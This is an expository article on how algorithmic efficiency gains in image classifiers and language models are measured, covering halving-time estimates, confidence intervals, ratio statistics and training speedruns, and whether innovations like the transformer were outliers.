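# Uncertainty and outliers in measured algorithmic efficiency gains for vision and language models

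## What an algorithmic efficiency gain is and what would make one an outlier

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large body of examples. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Developers can usually get a better network by using more arithmetic, but they can also find a better design or training method that reaches the same result with less. This second kind of improvement is called algorithmic progress, and several research groups have tried to estimate its rate. In two of the main estimates, the computation needed for a fixed performance halves about every nine months for image classifiers (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*) and about every eight months for language models (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmic progress in language models*).

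Both figures are averages with wide margins of error, and they are equally consistent with small improvements every month and with long periods of little progress interrupted by occasional large jumps. In language modelling, the usual candidates for such jumps are the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, and compute-optimal scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers split a compute budget between model size and training data. Whether these were statistical outliers depends on what one measures and on which scale.

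### Compute, accuracy and loss

Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For language models, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Two of these run the model forward, and roughly four work backwards through it to compute the corrections to its parameters. Training a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. Most papers do not report their total, so most compute figures in this literature are reconstructions from model design, data size and length of training.

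The standard test for image classifiers is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The version that most studies use has 1,000 categories and about 1.3 million training images, according to *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier's first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right label is among its five best guesses.

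Predicting text has no single right answer to score, so researchers measure language models by their loss, the average prediction error per token. This loss is a cross-entropy, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20, equivalent to guessing among 20 equally likely tokens.

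Neither accuracy nor loss is a good measure of progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five points. The first gain cuts the error rate about 500-fold, while the second cuts it by less than half. There is also no obvious way to convert points of accuracy into units of loss.

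Compute can supply one, because performance depends on it in a fairly regular way. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that dependence. In the simplest version that Kaplan and colleagues give for language models, which assumes the best use of each budget,

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ the training compute and $C_c$ a constant. The power, 0.05 here, is the scaling exponent. Many later versions add a floor, a loss that no amount of compute removes. With logarithmic axes the law is a straight line (after subtracting the floor, if there is one). It is a summary of experiments, though, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the slope can differ from one experimental regime to the next.

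Because the exponent is small, doubling compute lowers the loss by only about 3.4%, and a 10% cut takes roughly eight times the compute. Estimating compute from loss therefore magnifies errors, so a loss that is off by 1% gives a compute figure that is off by about 20%. This magnification explains some of the width of the published intervals.

### From one gain to a yearly rate

Suppose an old method reaches a loss of 3.2 with 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and a new method reaches the same loss with 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is 4, because the old method needs four times as much training compute to match it.

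The term comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which used it to put techniques applied after the main training run on a common scale. Their method holds compute fixed. It measures performance at compute $C$ with and without the technique, estimates the compute $C'$ at which the model without the technique would match the improved performance, and divides $C'$ by $C$. The estimate of $C'$ is usually an extrapolation, since nobody has trained the larger model without the technique. Hernandez and Brown instead fix performance and look for the least compute needed to reach it, as in the invented example. Both methods give the same answer if the old and new scaling curves are parallel on logarithmic axes.

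The old and new methods' performance curves need not be parallel, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function of compute, $f(C)$, such that the old method with compute $C$ and the new one with $C/f(C)$ perform equally well. If $f$ is constant, one number describes the innovation. If $f$ grows with compute, the gain is scale-dependent and must be stated for a particular compute level. The gain also depends on the reference algorithm, which is the older method in the comparison. If that method levels off before it reaches the target performance, no amount of compute is enough and the gain has no finite value.

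A newsletter post by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines effective compute as physical training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain. A laboratory that adopts the fourfold method and also uses ten times as many FLOP raises its effective compute 40-fold. Developers who only scaled up the old method would have needed 40 times the original compute to get the same result.

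Studies of whole fields usually report a halving time rather than single gains. The halving time is the number of months $T$ in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half. Some papers call it the doubling time of effective compute. The compute needed falls by a factor of $2^{12/T}$ per year.

| Halving time (months) | Gain per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64× | about 10<sup>18</sup>× |
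| 8 | 2.83× | about 33,000× |
| 16 | 1.68× | about 180× |
| 24 | 1.41× | 32× |

Doubling times stated in months can hide large differences in efficiency gains. Shortening the doubling time from 24 months to 16 raises the yearly factor only from about 1.4 to 1.7, while shortening it from 8 months to 2 multiplies the yearly factor by more than 20. Over ten years, an interval of 4 to 16 months covers gains from about a billionfold down to about 180-fold.

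Efficiency gains multiply, so a logarithmic scale is the natural way to compare them. Innovations with gains of 2, 2 and 16 contribute one, one and four doublings, which add up to six doublings, or a 64-fold gain. The largest innovation therefore accounts for two thirds of the progress. A change that doubles efficiency and one that halves it cancel out on this scale, whereas the plain average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which wrongly suggests a gain. The scale also affects how extreme an outlier looks. A 64-fold gain is 32 times as large as a twofold gain in plain numbers but only six times as large in doublings. Doublings add exactly only if innovations do not interfere with each other, and Hernandez and Brown caution that gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict. For example, two methods that remove the same waste produce a smaller combined gain than multiplying their separate gains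 would suggest.

### What an interval covers

A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that would contain the true value in 95 of 100 repeated studies, on average. The 95% describes how often the procedure succeeds. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists as misreadings the claims that one particular published interval has a 95% chance of containing the truth and that the data have refuted everything outside it. The values inside an interval are also not all equally compatible with the data.

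Most of the intervals that matter here come from a bootstrap, which uses repeated random sampling instead of formulas. With a data set of 200 published models, each round draws 200 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some models appear two or three times and about a third do not appear at all. Fitting the scaling law to that sample gives one estimate of the halving time. After 1,000 rounds, dropping the 25 lowest and 25 highest estimates leaves a 95% interval. The bootstrap can handle skewed estimates, and Erdil and Besiroglu relied on it because theirs were so skewed that ordinary standard errors were unreliable.

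The bootstrap estimates how far the answer would have moved if chance had supplied a somewhat different set of models. It doesn't account for error from a wrong formula, because every round fits the same one. Greenland and colleagues point out more generally that an interval has its stated coverage only if all the assumptions behind it are correct, including assumptions about how researchers chose the data and which results they decided to report.

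The assumption that matters most for outliers is that efficiency improves at a steady pace. Suppose efficiency stayed flat for a decade except for one 64-fold jump in the middle. That is six doublings in 120 months, so the true average halving time is 20 months. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of efficiency, using 200 noiseless observations spread evenly over the decade, would be too steep and give a halving time of about 13 months. A bootstrap would give an interval of roughly 13 to 14 months, which excludes the true average and doesn't reveal the jump.

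Real data are noisier and real studies fit more complex formulas, so these numbers don't correct the published ones. But Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge the problem. They assumed a constant rate of improvement because they had too few models per year to estimate anything more flexible, and they say their result does not show that the pace was constant.

### Two kinds of outlier

An innovation is an outlier if its compute-equivalent gain is too large to be a plausible draw from the distribution that fits the other innovations' gains, regardless of their dates. A break in the trend occurs when efficiency in a given year is far above the trend line through earlier years. A convenient measure of a break is the time the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain. A sudden 16-fold gain is equivalent to four years of progress if the trend's halving time is 12 months, or eight years if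 it is 24 months. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a search for discontinuities across technology in general, which collected about ninety suggestions, including the cotton gin.

An outlier may not break the yearly trend, because developers may adopt it gradually or because its gain depends on scale and is spread over many years as budgets grow. The trend can also break without an outlier, as when four ordinary twofold gains arrive in the same year and multiply to a 16-fold gain. Evidence about whether the transformer was an outlier may therefore be of little help in judging whether it broke the trend, and vice versa.

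How large a gain must be to count as an outlier depends on the tail of the distribution, which gives the probability of very large values. The tail is thin if the probability $P(X > x)$ that an innovation's gain $X$ exceeds $x$ falls at least as fast as some exponential $e^{-\lambda x}$ with $\lambda > 0$. It is heavy if this probability falls more slowly than every such exponential, as a power law $x^{-a}$ does.

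How surprising a large gain is depends heavily on the tail of the assumed distribution. Suppose half of all innovations bring more than a twofold gain. A thin-tailed distribution with that property is $P(X > x) = 2^{-(x-1)}$, and a heavy-tailed one is $P(X > x) = 1/x$, both for gains of 1 and upwards. The chance of exceeding a fourfold gain is one in eight under the first and one in four under the second, a difference that would be hard to detect with a dozen innovations. The chance of exceeding a 64-fold gain is about one in 10<sup>19</sup> under the first and one in 64 under the second. The same innovation is therefore nearly impossible under one distribution and expected now and then under the other, but the ordinary gains that make up nearly all the data barely help to distinguish the two. Whether the tail is thin or heavy also depends on the scale used. If the logarithm of the gain has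 an exponential tail, which is thin, the gain itself follows a power law, which is heavy-tailed.

Gundlach and colleagues ask whether algorithmic progress follows a smooth trend, like Moore's law, or comes in rare bursts separated by long periods without progress. The average rate cannot distinguish these patterns, because the decade with the single 64-fold jump has the same average as a decade of steady improvement at 1.52× a year. A study covering only the first four years of the decade with the jump would find no progress, while one covering the two years around the jump would report a halving time of four months.

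The two histories also support different forecasts. If the steady trend continues, efficiency will improve by about 3.5× over the next three years, and a forecast of that figure will be close. If 64-fold jumps arrive at random, once a decade on average, there is roughly a 75% chance of no gain over the next three years and a 25% chance of a gain of 64× or more.

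## Image classification measured at one fixed accuracy

Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI made the first systematic measurement of algorithmic efficiency in neural networks. Their fixed target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. By 2019, a network could match that accuracy with 44 times less compute than AlexNet. They estimated that the compute required halved every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times more efficient.

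### Counting the compute

AlexNet-level accuracy means 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. For most architectures, Hernandez and Brown used the example code that comes with the PyTorch software library and trained the network with the suggested settings for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. They noted the first epoch at which the network did at least as well as AlexNet. They then calculated the compute by multiplying the number of epochs up to that point by the 1.28 million images in an epoch and the FLOP spent on each image.

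AlexNet takes about 0.77 billion FLOP to classify an image and roughly three times as many to train on it. Its 90 epochs of training took 2.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 network whose developers supplied the figures, takes 0.39 billion FLOP per image and needed four epochs to reach the same accuracy, or 6.0 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP. AlexNet therefore took 44 times as much compute to train.

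Measured efficiency depended heavily on the schedule for the learning rate, which determines how far each correction moves the network's parameters. The usual schedule cuts the rate tenfold after 30 epochs. Many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, so the epoch count mostly reflected the timing of the cut. Hernandez and Brown instead lowered the rate smoothly for every network they trained except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

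### Five steps in seven years

The data set has 16 networks, only six of which ever held the efficiency record. OpenAI's public list of these records, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, gives their dates, and the ratio of successive compute totals gives the size of each step.

| Network | Date | Gain over AlexNet | Step from previous record | Months since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
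| AlexNet | June 2012 | 1 | – | – |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 4.3× | 4.3× | 27.5 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11× | 2.6× | 31 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 21× | 1.9× | 2.5 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 25× | 1.2× | 12 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 44× | 1.8× | 11 |

GoogLeNet alone accounts for 2.1 of the 5.5 doublings in efficiency, but its gain was close to the trend. At one doubling every 16 months, a 4.3-fold gain would take about 34 months, and GoogLeNet's took 27.5.

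The gains were irregular in 2017. Just before MobileNet appeared, the record had not improved for two and a half years, and the average since AlexNet implied a halving time of about 28 months. Eleven weeks later, after ShuffleNet, the same calculation gave 14 months. Hernandez and Brown report that most researchers found the gains surprisingly regular. Some of that regularity comes from the method, because a record can only improve, and half a dozen points that only rise will lie fairly close to some straight line whatever process produced them.

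Each step also compares whole networks, which combine many ideas. Batch normalization, a 2015 technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training, cut the compute needed to match the accuracy of one well-known classifier by a factor of 14, according to the figure Hernandez and Brown take from its inventors. That is more than three times the largest step in the table. Yet no record dates from 2015, and MobileNet, the first record-holder after the technique appeared, improved on GoogLeNet by only 2.6×. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they refer to different accuracies and designs. But a single innovation with a very large gain can evidently have little visible effect on a series of records.

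ResNet-50, a 2015 network, never held the record, although later record-holders adopted its shortcut connections between layers. It needed nearly twice GoogLeNet's compute because it was much larger than such an easy accuracy target required. When Hernandez and Brown scaled it down, the compute fell by a factor of 2.1, just enough to beat GoogLeNet by their figures. A different choice of model sizes would therefore have added another small improvement to the table.

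### Errors without an interval

Hernandez and Brown give no confidence interval, and their table has a single epoch count for each network. They do discuss several things that could change the result. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, and the last 28 added 0.3 points. If training had stopped at 62, the total gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. The entire difference comes from the first step, which shrinks from 4.3× to about 3×. At the other end of the series, EfficientNet's four epochs are a whole-number count. If it reached the target accuracy just after the third epoch, the total gain is closer to 59×.

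None of this changes the halving time much. A 30-fold gain over seven years gives 17 months and a 59-fold gain gives 14, because the period is long and the halving time depends only on the logarithm of the gain. The sizes of the individual steps, which are needed to judge whether any one step was an outlier, are the least reliable numbers in the study. The smoother learning-rate schedule often accounted for a factor of two to four, which is as large as most of the steps.

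The series can start only once a model has reached the target accuracy, so it leaves out whatever AlexNet itself gained over earlier methods. Hernandez and Brown consider this the most important omission. They suspect that new capabilities of this kind may represent gains of 100× or more, and therefore regard 44× as an underestimate. They didn't measure this, and the guess is loose. Still, if image classification made a great jump in these years, AlexNet is an obvious place to look for it.

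The rate also varies by task. The same paper reports a 61-fold gain in machine translation over three years and an eightfold gain in the board game Go over about one year, although the Go result comes from a single research group.

### Easy and hard targets

VGG-11, a 2014 network, shows how much the measured efficiency gain depends on the chosen accuracy. It needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach 79.1%, so by this measure it was less efficient. But it eventually reached 86.8%, while AlexNet as Hernandez and Brown trained it never exceeded 79.1%. With a target of 85%, VGG-11's gain over that AlexNet would have no finite value.

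Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the measured contribution of algorithms depends on the accuracy target. An old design can reach an easy target with moderately more compute, so better algorithms seem to contribute little. As the target approaches the best accuracy the old design can attain, the compute it needs grows without limit, and algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the progress. An easy target also tests designs at a small scale, where some good ones do badly. They cite an experiment by the researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a miniature image transformer performed poorly when it had only as much compute as a 1989 network.

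Hernandez and Brown also checked a second target, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50. EfficientNet reached it with a tenth of the compute, which they reported as a halving time of 17 months, and they were surprised at how close this was to the 16 months for the first target. The agreement deserves little weight because it rests on one pair of networks and the published figures are inconsistent. A tenfold gain over the stated four years implies a halving time of 14 months, and the two networks' compute totals on OpenAI's list differ by a factor of 23 rather than 10.

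Erdil and Besiroglu calculated the halving time at five levels of top-1 accuracy. Their own estimate of nine months comes from a regression on published results.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

They conclude that estimates by the fixed-target method can vary about tenfold with the threshold. Nearly all of that spread comes from the last row, since the halving time shortens by only about 30% between the 60% and 84% thresholds. It drops at 88% because their formula for accuracy multiplies a compute term by a data term, and neither can exceed 1, so the data term caps accuracy. With their coefficients, a network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images could not pass about 86% in 2012 with any amount of compute, and the cap was still just under 88% ten years later. Near the cap, a slight rise in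 it greatly reduces the compute required. The halving time of 0.67 months reflects this effect and is not evidence that researchers were doubling efficiency every three weeks.

Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that AlexNet's low accuracy helps to explain why Hernandez and Brown found 16 months rather than the nine in their own estimate, but their table gives this little support. They put AlexNet's top-1 accuracy at about 63%, and at 60% the table still gives 7.7 months, less than half of 16. Most of the gap must have another source, perhaps the different selection of models. It could also be chance, since Erdil and Besiroglu's 95% interval of 4 to 25 months includes 16.

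### Old networks with new software

Re-running old networks makes comparisons fairer in one way, since every network uses the same hardware and counting rule. But a re-implementation may differ from the original network. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded re-implementations from their data, partly because they found the reported accuracies unreliable and partly because old designs might benefit unnoticed from modern software. That benefit would make old networks look better than they were and later progress look smaller.

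Their main examples are faster libraries for graphics processors, which seem a minor worry here because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library shortens training time without changing that count. Changes to the training recipe are more serious. Hernandez and Brown believe that their AlexNet started from better initial parameter values than the original, which would make 44× too low. But only the later networks got the smooth learning-rate schedule, which pushes the figure up.

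The final accuracies don't show which effect is larger. The re-run AlexNet reached about 79%, compared with 83% in the original paper, and the re-run VGG-11 reached 86.8%, compared with 93%. Some of the shortfall may come from differences in testing, because not all the original papers used the single central crop of each image that Hernandez and Brown used. The re-run AlexNet may be better or worse than the original, and the direction of the overall bias is unknown.

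### Training-speed contests

Public contests have since adopted the fixed-target design, usually measuring training time instead of FLOP. Time is a poor substitute when entrants choose their own machines. On Stanford DAWN's *ImageNet Training* leaderboard, the time to reach 93% top-5 accuracy fell from 18 minutes in September 2018 to 2 minutes 38 seconds in March 2020, but this speedup combines the effects of better algorithms, better hardware and better use of that hardware.

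Contests with fixed hardware are more informative. One uses CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, and a single A100 graphics processor. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) also reports times of 10.4 seconds for 95% accuracy and 46.3 seconds for 96%, so 96% took 14 times as long as 94%. The record for 94% then fell to 2.59 seconds, 1.98 and, in 2026, 1.828, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. Starting from Jordan's 3.29 seconds, the successive speedups were 1.27×, 1.31× and 1.08×.

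The longest sequence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants use eight H100 processors to train a language model of about 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28. They may not change the training text, and they must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. The table combines the history in Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024) with the later total from METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities.

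| Period | New records | Training time (minutes) | Total gain | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 20 | 45 to 2.93 | 15× | 1.15× |
| February 2025 to March 2026 | 56 | 3.00 to 1.43 | 2.1× | 1.013× |

The second row starts higher because the organisers changed the timing rules. The time halved every two months for the first eight months, and about every 13 months after that. Within this slower period, the record stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025 and then fell by a fifth in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

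Much of the rapid early progress came from catching up with known methods. METR sorted the records by origin and found that ideas imported from existing papers and libraries contributed a factor of 6.7 to the 31-fold total, adapted ideas a factor of 3.0 and newly invented ones a factor of 1.6. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) attributes nearly all of the gain to using fewer FLOP and spreads it over the whole period since the original GPT-2 of 2019, which gives about 1.6× a year, or a halving time of about 17 months.

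Even the early steps were uneven. The median gain among the first 20 was about 1.09×, and the four largest, between 1.3× and 1.5×, made up half of the progress measured in doublings. The largest, 1.47×, combined four separate changes. Muon, a new method for updating the parameters, brought a gain of 1.26× when it first appeared. METR classes it as a breakthrough, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. An important idea can therefore produce a gain that is not an outlier, at least at this scale.

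Contestants can submit improvements too small for a paper, so the typical step is bound to be smaller than in the ImageNet table. By May 2026 the steps were about as small as the measurement errors. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a record of 81.2 seconds, which beat the previous one by 0.6 seconds, or 0.7%. The code for the old record, officially about 81.8 seconds, took 85.9 seconds on a rented machine with eight of the same processors.

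No step in the speedrun's history reaches a factor of two. But the contest started in 2024 from a transformer design, and its rules fix the data and keep the model size roughly constant. METR also points out that failed attempts are not recorded. The speedrun is good evidence that many small gains can multiply into a large one within a mature design, but it doesn't show how much efficiency improved with the move to that design.

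## Image classification estimated from 124 published models

Erdil and Besiroglu collected published results for 124 ImageNet classifiers, without re-running any of them, and fitted a single formula in which accuracy depends on training compute, the amount of training data and the year. They measure algorithmic progress as the effect of the year when compute and data are held fixed. This approach uses far more networks than Hernandez and Brown's 16 and needs no accuracy target. But the result depends on the formula, and the 95% interval for the halving time runs from under four months to over two years.

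### The data and the formula

Erdil and Besiroglu extended a data set from *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), a survey of 1,058 papers in five areas of machine learning. In that survey, compute alone explained 43% of the variance in ImageNet performance. The other 57% comes from better designs, more data, differences in testing, and chance, which the regression has to separate.

The sample includes at most three models from any one paper and excludes re-implementations. Papers often report several sizes of the same network, and because these share most of their design, a dozen of them provide much less information than a dozen unrelated networks. The sample includes fewer models from the earlier years than from the later ones. More than half of the models used the same training set, the standard ImageNet collection, so there is little variation from which to estimate the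 effect of data.

The formula is a product of two terms, one for compute and one for data:

$$P = \sigma\left(\alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}\,t + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \ln C\right) \times \sigma\left(\beta_1 + \beta_{\text{year}}\,t + \beta_{\text{data}} \ln D\right)$$

Here $P$ is top-1 accuracy as a fraction, $C$ is training compute, $D$ is the number of training images and $t$ is the number of years since 2012. The logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An input of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88 and 4 gives 0.98.

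In the compute term, $\alpha_1$ sets the starting level in 2012, $\alpha_{\text{compute}}$ is how much the input rises when compute grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), and $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ is how much it rises in a year if compute stays the same. The three $\beta$ coefficients play the same roles for data. Because the terms multiply, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy, however plentiful the other is. With unlimited amounts of both, accuracy approaches 100%. This limit is slightly too high, since perhaps 1% to 2% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, but the difference matters little for networks with accuracies of around 90% or less.

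At high accuracy the formula turns into a scaling law. For large $x$, $\sigma(x)$ is close to $1 - e^{-x}$, so the error rate is approximately

$$1 - P \approx A\,e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}} t}\,C^{-\alpha_{\text{compute}}} + B\,e^{-\beta_{\text{year}} t}\,D^{-\beta_{\text{data}}}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants. In this form $\alpha_{\text{compute}}$ is a scaling exponent. Its estimated value is 0.154, which means that doubling compute removes about 10% of the first part of the error. The estimate for $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ is 0.159, so a year of better algorithms removes about 15%.

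### From coefficients to a halving time

The compute term stays the same as long as $\alpha_{\text{year}}\,t + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \ln C$ does. After $T$ years the first part has grown by $\alpha_{\text{year}} T$, so $\ln C$ can fall by $\alpha_{\text{year}} T / \alpha_{\text{compute}}$ without any loss. Halving compute lowers $\ln C$ by $\ln 2$. Setting the two equal gives the halving time in years:

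$$T = \ln 2 \times \frac{\alpha_{\text{compute}}}{\alpha_{\text{year}}} = 0.693 \times \frac{0.154}{0.159} \approx 0.67$$

That is 8.1 months. The paper also states the yearly gain as a 100.96% expansion of the effective compute budget. This figure is a rate on the natural-logarithm scale, so the budget grows by a factor of $e^{1.01}$, or about 2.7, each year rather than doubling.

This calculation leaves out the data term, which also improves with time in the fitted formula. The compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy with a fixed number of images therefore falls a little faster than calculated. This is probably why the paper's halving times for particular accuracy targets are below eight months, even for easy ones.

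The headline figure of nine months is the average over the bootstrap resamples (8.95 months), with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. The interval extends about three times as far above the average as below it.

### Dividing by a number that may be close to zero

Most of the lopsidedness comes from dividing by $\alpha_{\text{year}}$, which has its own interval of 0.028 to 0.212. If $\alpha_{\text{compute}}$ is exactly 0.154, lowering $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ from 0.159 to 0.139 lengthens the halving time by about one month, from 8.1 to 9.2, while the same reduction from 0.048 to 0.028 lengthens it by 19 months, from 27 to 46. The halving time is infinite when $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ is zero and negative when $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ is below zero, which would mean that algorithms were getting worse.

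Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that a ratio of this kind has no true mean or variance if its denominator is normally distributed. The denominator occasionally comes so close to zero that the ratio is enormous, and these rare values keep the average from converging, however many draws it includes. If the denominator is far enough from zero, one can ignore these values and use an approximate mean and variance.

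The statistician E. C. Fieller published the classic solution in a series of papers between 1932 and 1954. His idea was to avoid the division. To test whether the halving time could be some value $T$, one looks at the difference $\ln 2 \times \alpha_{\text{compute}} - T \times \alpha_{\text{year}}$, which should be zero, apart from estimation error, if $T$ is right. A difference is much better behaved than a ratio. The 95% confidence set consists of every $T$ for which the difference is within about two standard errors of zero:

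$$\left|\ln 2\,\alpha_{\text{compute}} - T\,\alpha_{\text{year}}\right| \le 1.96\sqrt{(\ln 2)^2 s_c^2 - 2T \ln 2\, s_{cy} + T^2 s_y^2}$$

where $s_c$ and $s_y$ are the standard errors of the two coefficients and $s_{cy}$ is their covariance, which measures how far their errors move together.

von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, give a picture of the same result. Plot the denominator on the horizontal axis and the numerator on the vertical one. The estimate is a point, the uncertainty is an ellipse around it, and the ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the point. The two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse enclose a wedge, and the slopes inside the wedge are the confidence set. As the ellipse moves towards the vertical axis, the upper line becomes very steep while the lower one barely changes. Once the ellipse touches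 the axis, the set has no upper limit, and if the ellipse covers the origin, the data exclude no ratio whatever.

For a rough idea of the size of this effect, suppose again that $\alpha_{\text{compute}}$ is known exactly, and that $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ has a symmetric standard error of 0.047, about a quarter of the width of its published interval. Fieller's method then gives a range of 5.1 to 19 months around the estimate of 8.1. This range extends almost four times as far above the estimate as below it, even though the error in the coefficient is symmetric. If the standard error were 1.7 times as large, the range would have no upper limit.

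The error in $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ isn't symmetric either. Its interval extends 0.131 below the estimate but only 0.053 above it, and dividing by a small value inflates the result. With an unchanged numerator, an $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ of 0.028 would give 46 months, but the published interval ends at 25.4, so something must offset this effect. Presumably the resamples with a very small $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ tend to have a smaller $\alpha_{\text{compute}}$ too, which cancels part of the error.

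Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that algorithms expand the effective data budget by about 38% a year, with an interval from −47% to 134%. If these are logarithmic rates, the halving time for data is about 22 months. Halving time is calculated by dividing by the rate, and the rate's interval includes zero, so the matching confidence set contains every value above 6 months and every negative value below about −18 months. The regression therefore can't establish whether classifiers became more data-efficient. The language-model study also gives negative halving times for data.

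An ordinary bootstrap reports the range of a finite list of ratios, so its confidence set is always bounded. Franz cites proofs that any method that always gives bounded sets can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. The problem is worst when the denominator is close to zero, so it is serious for the data estimate and probably modest for the compute estimate.

The skewness also affects the main estimate. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, advises against replacing the original estimate with the average of the bootstrap results, because doing so counts any bias in the estimate twice. The average of a ratio also depends heavily on how close the denominator gets to zero. On this advice, 8.1 months is a better central figure than 8.95.

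### Several peaks and a hundred resamples

The range is also wide because quite different combinations of coefficients fit the published accuracies about equally well. Fitting the formula means searching for the coefficients with the highest likelihood, which is the probability of the observed accuracies if those coefficients were true. The usual formula for standard errors measures how sharply the likelihood falls around its highest peak, but here the likelihood has several peaks, far apart and nearly equal in height. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute this to the size and quality of their data.

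In 2% to 5% of the resamples, depending on the version of the formula, a different peak came out highest and the coefficients jumped. A 95% interval cuts off 2.5% of the resamples at each end, so it would exclude all the jumps if 2% of the resamples jumped to one side, but would extend far enough to include some of them if 4% did.

The small number of resamples makes this worse. Erdil and Besiroglu used 100, so two or three results determine each end of the interval. Hesterberg recommends 1,000 for a rough answer and 10,000 for routine use. With 100 resamples, the standard error of a 2.5% tail is 1.6 percentage points, so a cutoff meant to exclude the outer 2.5% could easily exclude 1% or 4%.

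The paper's own figures disagree by about as much as one would expect from this. The yearly compute gain and the halving time express the same ratio, so converting the endpoints of a bootstrap interval of this kind for one should give the interval for the other. The paper's interval for the yearly gain, 24.60% to 215.18%, converts to halving times of 3.9 to 34 months, but the paper reports 3.55 to 25.40 months.

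Different confidence levels can't explain the difference between the two intervals. The paper labels some of its intervals 95% in one place and 90% in another, but a 90% interval from the same resamples would lie inside the 95% one, and neither of these intervals lies inside the other. Separate sets of 100 resamples could easily differ this much. If 90% is the correct label for the halving time, the 95% interval would be wider than the one reported.

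Erdil and Besiroglu also needed priors to keep the fit stable. A prior is an assumption, made before looking at the data, about which coefficient values are plausible, and it pulls the fit towards those values. The interval is therefore narrower than it would be if it were based on the 124 models alone.

### What the ends of the interval imply

| | Halving time (months) | Gain per year | Gain over eight years |
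|---|---|---|---|
| Fast end | 3.55 | 10.4× | about 140 million× |
| Point estimates | 8.1 | 2.8× | about 3,900× |
| Bootstrap average | 8.95 | 2.5× | about 1,700× |
| Slow end | 25.40 | 1.4× | about 14× |

The two ends of the interval imply eight-year gains that differ by a factor of about ten million. Erdil and Besiroglu's summary rounds the interval to 4 to 25 months, and moving the fast end from 3.55 to 4 months cuts the eight-year gain from 140 million-fold to 17 million-fold.

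Hernandez and Brown's measurements make both ends of the interval hard to believe. Their AlexNet took 2.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP to train. At the fast end, a 140-million-fold gain would let a 2020 network reach the same accuracy with about 2 billion FLOP, which is less than AlexNet used to train on a single image once. The slow end implies a gain of about 10× over seven years, where Hernandez and Brown found 44×. This second comparison is looser, because they followed the most efficient networks and the regression describes typical ones. Still, the middle of the interval is much more credible than either end, so treating every value between 4 and 25 months as equally likely overstates the uncertainty.

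Forecasters have tended to make the opposite mistake and carry forward only the central figure. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the vision estimate of 0.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. It equates this with about four orders of magnitude since 2014 and describes another four as more likely than not. Over ten years, the ends of the published interval would give 1.4 and 10.2 orders of magnitude.

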